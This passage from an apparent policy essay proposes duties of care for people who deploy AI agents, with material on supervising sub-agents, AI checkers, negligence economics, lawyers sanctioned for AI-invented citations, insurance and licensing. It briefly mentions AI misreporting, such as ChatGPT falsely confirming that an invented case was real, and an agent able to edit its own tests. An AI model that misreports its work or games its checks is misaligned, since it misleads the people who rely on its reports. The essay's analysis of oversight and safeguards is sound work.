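IMDA recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject requests, because a reviewer who quickly approves everything may be rubber-stamping. It also recommends blocking an action when the supervisor cannot be reached. Both recommendations are sensible, although a manager with a rejection target might reject harmless requests to meet it.

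In NSPE's Case 86-2, a chief engineer also had too many projects to review in detail. He could at least rely on his engineers to take care, because they might lose their jobs or licences for careless work. The manager of fifty copies of the same model has no such assurance. The copies may all make the same mistake at the same time, so the manager also needs a way to stop them all at once.

### An agent that hires other agents

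An agent given a large task may start other agents to do parts of it, or buy services from another company's agent. Since software cannot take legal responsibility, the practitioner should supervise the whole group as if it were one agent.

Limits have to apply jointly to an agent and any agents it starts. If an agent may spend $500 without approval and starts ten others with the same limit, together they could spend $5,500 without anyone's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against letting agents change their own privileges, and would allow an agent to delegate unapproved work only with an expiry date and a record of who granted what. IMDA similarly recommends that an agent's authority generally not be transferable, but acknowledges that current identity systems handle chains of agents poorly. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,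 2026) addressed the design of such systems for NIST in October 2026.

A practitioner meets the duty by deciding in advance whether the agent may start other agents, capping their combined access and spending, and keeping a log that traces each action back to a person. A practitioner falls well short of the duty by letting one agent approve a request that another agent was supposed to send to a human, or by letting an agent send customer data to an outside service that nobody has vetted. If the outside company promises to do the work properly, it may share liability, but the practitioner still has to answer for choosing it or for letting the agent choose.

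### Objections to the standard

The standard "in proportion to the harm possible" clearly rules out some practices, such as keeping the only backup beside the original, but in a wide middle ground it doesn't settle how many lines of code a developer should read. Negligence law in general has the same limitation. Drivers, for example, must go at a reasonable speed for the conditions as well as obey the speed limit. Companies can fill some of the gap with their own rules, as Dayos did when it sorted its IT requests.

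Others worry that a standard would freeze practice, because courts might demand the precautions of 2026 long after better ones existed. The duties reduce this risk by describing results, such as an independent check, rather than particular products. The duty to get a person's approval is the most likely to become outdated. The guidance from CISA and its allies limits agents to low-risk tasks, which could also hold back useful work if a court treated the limit as permanent. But the agencies recommend expanding an agent's autonomy gradually as experience grows, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows that courts can require newer precautions.

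The objection on behalf of junior staff is more serious. A junior developer who had no say in the choice of agent, its access or the number of changes to review each day can end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Htin gives the example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, while the company settled with the victim's family. The driver was at fault because she had been streaming a television programme, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably lose concentration.

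If duties depend on control, junior developers are obliged to do only what they can. That includes reading the changes assigned to them for review, saying when a change is too hard for them to judge, and reporting a dangerous setup. English law treats junior doctors similarly. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal held them to the standard of the post they filled, but one judge added that they could often meet it by asking a senior colleague for help. Junior developers who ask for help and are told to approve the change anyway have a good defence, though the standard does little to protect their jobs.

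The standard requires an independent check, which need not be done by a human. This answers the last objection, that human checks may lower accuracy, as happened when the supervisor replaced good database changes with faulty ones.

### When the best checker is another AI

In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did. A practitioner who relied only on the human check would be less careful than one who used the automatic check. Practitioners should therefore be able to meet their duty to verify by using an AI checker, if four conditions are met.

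- **The practitioner has evidence that it works on this kind of task.** One way to get it is to plant known faults and compare how many the checker and a competent person find. Even if the checker finds all 50 of 50 planted faults, it could still be missing up to about 6 percent of similar ones.
- **It is independent enough.** It should not see the first agent's explanation of its work before judging it, and the first agent must not be able to edit its tests or instructions.
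- **Its refusal is binding.** If the checker rejects an action or breaks down, the action does not go ahead until a person has looked into it.
- **A person remains responsible for it.** That person sets the criteria, examines a sample of what the checker passed as well as what it blocked, and tests it again whenever either model changes.

The checker will still miss some faults, so it cannot replace restricted access and backups. A practitioner should also require a person's approval for actions that could kill someone or destroy a business, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for high-stakes actions. If a fair test showed that this approval made the actions no safer, it would be better to spend the money on a physical safeguard, such as a high-water alarm at the pumping station that works independently of the software.

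An AI checker, however good, would not meet North Carolina's guidelines for sealed designs. Under the AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system even if an automatic check catches more of its mistakes than they do. In an ordinary negligence case, the practitioner would have to persuade a jury that relying on one machine to check another was careful, and the checker's record of catching planted faults would probably be the best evidence available.

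## How such a standard would change deployment

A company deciding whether to follow these seven duties will compare what they cost with what it expects to pay if it ignores them. The law can affect both how carefully the company uses each agent and how many agents it uses. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguished these as the level of care and the level of activity in a 1980 article.

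### Careful companies with too many agents

Negligence law gives a company a good reason to be careful, because a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. But this also lets it ignore those accidents when it decides whether to add another agent, whereas under strict liability it would have to take their cost into account.

Suppose a company uses agents to maintain control software for pumping stations. Supervising each agent properly costs $2,000 a year and reduces the flood damage it is expected to cause from $10,000 to $3,000, so the supervision is worthwhile. Each additional agent earns less than the one before, because the company assigns the most valuable work first.

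| Agent | Yearly earnings | After supervision | After supervision and expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $12,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 2nd | $9,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| 3rd | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 4th | $4,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| 5th | $2,500 | $500 | −$2,500 |
| 6th | $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$4,000 |

The company runs five agents under a negligence rule, all carefully supervised, and three under strict liability. The fourth and fifth agents add $2,500 to its profits but leave the company and its neighbours together $3,500 worse off.

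A court could in theory rule that five agents were too many, but it would need to know how much each one earned the company. In practice, courts judge how carefully people do something, not whether they needed to do it. In a driving case, for example, they ask how well someone drove, not whether the trip was necessary. The seven duties go a little further. They require a practitioner to judge whether a task is fit to delegate, and a manager breaches them by running more agents than he can supervise. But a company can meet both duties and keep adding agents if it hires enough reviewers.

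The example assumes that the company receives all the benefit. If the fourth agent also reduced pollution by an amount worth $1,500 a year to the town, it would be worth running, but strict liability would still discourage the company from running it.

### When a company does not expect to pay

Even the incentive to take care is weaker than it looks. In the earlier customer records example, a company faced a 2 percent yearly chance of a $1 million accident, or an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Restricted credentials and separate backups cost $5,000, so a company that expected to pay for its carelessness would buy them.

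If that company had only $200,000 in assets and no insurance, it could not lose more than $200,000. Carelessness would then cost it an expected 0.02 × $200,000, or $4,000 a year, which is less than the precautions would cost.

A breach that is hard to prove has the same effect. If victims can prove a rich company's carelessness only one time in five, its expected damages are 0.2 × $20,000, which is again $4,000. For a poor company whose carelessness is equally hard to prove, they are 0.2 × $4,000, or $800.

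Victims of an agent's mistake will often have trouble proving breach because they do not have the logs and may not know that an agent was involved. A company that expects its logs to look bad may prefer to keep few. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they have much less power over one that never recorded anything. North Carolina's licensing board removes this incentive for sealed work by making the engineer prove responsible charge.

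Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability similarly discourages developers of frontier models from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers are a good test case for a duty to verify because they already have one and courts punish them for breaking it. The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules that most states have adopted in some form. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, as requiring lawyers to understand the risks of generative AI, verify its output and supervise its use. How much checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task.

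The ABA's opinion also draws on Model Rule 5.3, which covers help from nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyers' conduct is compatible with the lawyers' own duties. The lawyers are responsible for misconduct that they ordered, approved or knew about in time to prevent. Like responsible charge, the rule is about supervising people, but the opinion uses it to require firms to have policies and training on AI.

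The best-known breach came earlier, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was, much as a developer might accept an agent's report that the tests passed. That June, Judge Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He attached one of the fake cases to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases at first added the fake case's text as if it were genuine.

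England's High Court gave a similar warning in *Ayinde* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also found that guidance alone was not enough, and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. In doing so, it came close to saying that the deployer owes duties as well as the practitioner.

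American appeals courts have since left lawyers few excuses for failing to verify their work. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the Sixth Circuit's view that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", and says a February 2026 Fifth Circuit decision suggests that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the problem.

### Why the cases kept rising

Despite these warnings, the number of cases grew quickly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving material that AI made up. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) in the ABA Journal. In Canada, National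 Magazine's *The Missing Defendant in Canada's Fictitious Case Law Crisis* counted 249 invented citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and April 2026, although courts there had told parties to disclose their use of AI.

The number most likely rose because people used AI in far more filings. If people make 1,000 filings with AI and 5 percent contain an invented case, courts receive 50 bad filings. If they later make 18,000 and only 1 percent are bad, courts receive 180. The count more than triples even though people have become five times as careful, or their tools five times as reliable.

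Nobody knows how many filings are made with AI. The nearest thing to an estimate is a study of 1,600 federal filings by people without lawyers, which put AI-generated text at 1 percent in 2023 and 18 percent in early 2026. But Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the study relied on an AI-text detector whose accuracy nobody had tested on legal writing.

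The count also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The total will rise if judges look harder.

Many of the people in the database also owe no professional duty. UNC Law Library found that about 60 percent of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported that 64 percent of the British cases involved people without lawyers and 18 percent involved lawyers, but warned that these figures do not show which group makes more mistakes. Still, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counted more than 800 cases worldwide involving licensed lawyers.

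The penalties may also be too small. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reported at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted over 220 federal cases in the same period. That is roughly $660 a case, or about two hours' work for a lawyer who charges $300 an hour. Penalties also vary widely. One lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 and faced a recommendation that the Alabama bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a dissent in a Seventh Circuit case where the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care. Lawyers probably care more about their reputations than about any of these sums, but the risk to their reputations didn't deter hundreds of them.

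The rise may have ended. Robert reported 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Some of the fall may reflect a delay in recording cases, because old decisions are still being added to the database. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found 2,203 cases in a public tracker, apparently the same one. Of these, 1,264 dated from 2026 and 939 from earlier years, and the earlier cases alone exceeded the late December total by over 200.

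Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because it found no consistent decline in invented citations from one GPT model to the next. But *Commit or Abstain?* follows that pattern only up to GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. If Charlotin is right, better technology contributed more to the fall than the duty to verify did.

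A duty to verify will probably work less well for engineers than for lawyers in one respect, because violations are harder to detect. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the citation sits in a public document, where an opponent has every reason to look for it and free software can find it in seconds. A developer who approves an agent's code without reading it leaves no such trace. But a developer who loses the company's live database suffers the consequences directly, and so has reasons to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit.

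### Insurance, clients and employers

Practitioners are more likely to encounter the standard in an insurance application, a client's contract or an employer's rules than in court, where few will have to defend their supervision.

Professional liability insurance pays when someone sues a firm over careless work. Before renewing a policy, an insurer can ask who may give an AI agent live credentials and where the backups are, then charge more or refuse cover if it dislikes the answers. After heavy losses from ransomware, for example, many insurers began to require multi-factor login. Pricing cover for agents is harder because insurers have few past claims to base it on.

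Some insurers have moved to exclude the risk. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, written for professional liability and some other policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. By contrast, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began in 2025 to insure companies, through a firm called Armilla, against claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

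A broad exclusion gives a wealthy firm more reason to be careful, because it would have to pay any damages itself. With a small firm, the exclusion mostly leaves victims unpaid. The firm in the pumping station example ended up $337,600 out of pocket, which without insurance might have bankrupted it before the householders received everything they were owed.

The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) examined how engineering firms are responding to AI. The institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, drafted a list of risks from a literature review and then interviewed 21 people from six groups: engineering firms, public owners of infrastructure, technology vendors, AI consultants, licensing authorities, and insurance and legal specialists.

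The interviewees largely agreed that AI does not reduce an engineer's responsibility. The legal and insurance specialists thought liability would come from failing to review AI's work rather than from using AI. Several people expected firms to need better records of why engineers accepted or rejected AI's assumptions, but generally not of every exchange with the software. A few expected courts eventually to ask why a firm had not used AI to check its work, which would give firms a reason to buy more AI to meet their duty to verify.

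Public owners mostly cared about results. One told the researchers, "I care whether the answer is right." But a couple of interviewees had seen owners add contract clauses on AI, covering disclosure, confidentiality, prior approval or use on sensitive projects. Such a clause can be more precise than negligence law. For example, a water company could require a simulator test with a blocked sensor without having to persuade a jury that the test was reasonable. The company could also limit how many tasks agents are given, which negligence law rarely does.

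The institute advises firms to decide which engineering activities always need professional review, to stop schedule pressure from weakening that review, and to reassess their insurance as they use more AI. This advice is sensible, but the institute's study did not test whether any of it reduces mistakes. The institute acknowledges that its 21 interviewees were not a representative sample. Their agreement is also less striking because the interviews started from a list of risks the institute had already drawn up. People with a stake in the profession also seem likely to say that engineers are still needed.

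Employers' rules are the quickest way to change what practitioners do, because an employer controls the credentials and the schedule. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules by filing a brief with invented cases, but spared one of them a $3,000 sanction. That lawyer had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it anyway. A developer who gets an agent's 2,000-line change an hour before release is in a similar position, and a rule barring such late changes would help more than a reminder to read carefully.

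### How large the effects would be

Narrower permissions are the most likely result of a legal standard, because they cost little and are easy to prove in court. Companies that expect their logs to show they were careful would probably keep better ones too, but other companies might not.

Extra review would slow releases, though maybe not by much. At the company that doubled its output, the average developer had about 44 changes merged a month, and 32 percent of all changes, or about 14 per developer, received no human review. If each took 20 minutes to review, that would add just under five hours of review per developer, or 3 percent of a 160-hour month. Good review would take more time than this, because complicated changes take longer and tired reviewers miss things.

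Medicine offers better evidence on whether fear of lawsuits makes people waste money on precautions. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared American states that had limited malpractice liability with those that had not, and reported in 1996 that the limits cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 percent without substantially more deaths or complications. In 2019 Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. But Myungho Paik and colleagues found no fall in spending after Texas capped damages in 2003.

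Defensive medicine therefore seems real but modest. The equivalent in software might be smaller, because a hospital can often charge for an unnecessary scan, while a software company usually pays for its own unnecessary reviews. The studies also covered a profession that already did a lot of checking. Where a third of software changes go unchecked, some of the extra checking would prevent accidents.

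Some companies would probably comply only on paper. A company could copy a competitor's AI policy and training slides to have something to show a court, and change little else. Even policies adopted in good faith can fail. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee filed a brief with invented quotations. When someone pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He had to pay $2,500 himself, while the firm received no penalty.

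People also learn to pass the specific check they face. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) reports a growing number of briefs in which every case is real but no lawyer seems to have thought about the argument. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client had no need to give up, which a citation checker would not catch. Similarly, a rule that every change needs an approval will produce approvals, but not necessarily careful review.

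Strict rules can also lead people to hide their use of AI. A developer whose client bans agents, or whose insurer excludes them, has a reason not to mention using one. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. Hidden use is more dangerous than open use because nobody else knows that the work needs checking. A rule that permits agents under stated conditions is therefore likely to work better than a ban.

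Clients might also turn to cheaper providers who hold no licence, or run an agent themselves. Something like this may be happening in law, where more people now represent themselves. According to Georgetown Law, the study of federal filings suggested that AI may be creating new litigants or persuading people to drop their lawyers. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts objects that nobody has shown AI to be the cause and that rising consumer debt could also explain the increase. The law limits such a shift for sealed engineering work but not for ordinary software, so a standard that applied only to licensed engineers would mostly favour people without a licence.

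### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence. Applicants would complete standardised training and demonstrate their competence. Once licensed, they would have to follow technical and ethical standards that the profession wrote for each field, and could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care.

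Sharma argues for such a standard mainly because the alternatives are weak. Companies pursue profit, the government lacks the speed and expertise to keep up, and people who sue technology companies have had little success. Engineers, however, make the decisions that determine whether a product is safe. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced within months of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, some of them built, tested and deployed in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, which Sharma's proposal would treat as malpractice. The studies concluded that none of the tools was ready for use on patients, though hospitals were already using some.

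A licence would also apply before an accident, so it would not depend on victims proving breach or on companies being able to pay. It could succeed where software licensing failed because it would be mandatory, while the earlier exam was voluntary for most developers.

The proposal's scope is hard to define. At PocketOS, it would presumably have covered the engineers at Anthropic and Cursor, but the clearest lapses were leaving a token in a readable file and storing backups beside the live data. Neither involved building an AI product. Extending the licence to everyone who connects an agent to a company's systems would cover those decisions, but also much of the software industry, including people who write a few instructions and offer the result as a product.

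Regulatory capture is another danger. A few companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, so their staff would probably help write the exam and the standards. They might choose requirements that their own products already meet and small competitors cannot afford to meet. Sharma wants the profession to police itself, which increases this risk, although state boards with members from outside the industry could reduce it.

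Sharma hopes to move control over design from companies to engineers. The most difficult objection is that a company can still overrule or dismiss an engineer who refuses to approve a product. A structural engineer's refusal can stop construction because the law requires an engineer's seal before building begins. An AI licence would need a similar rule barring companies from releasing a product until a named engineer has approved it. It would also need to protect engineers who refuse, or the company could keep asking until it found one who agreed.
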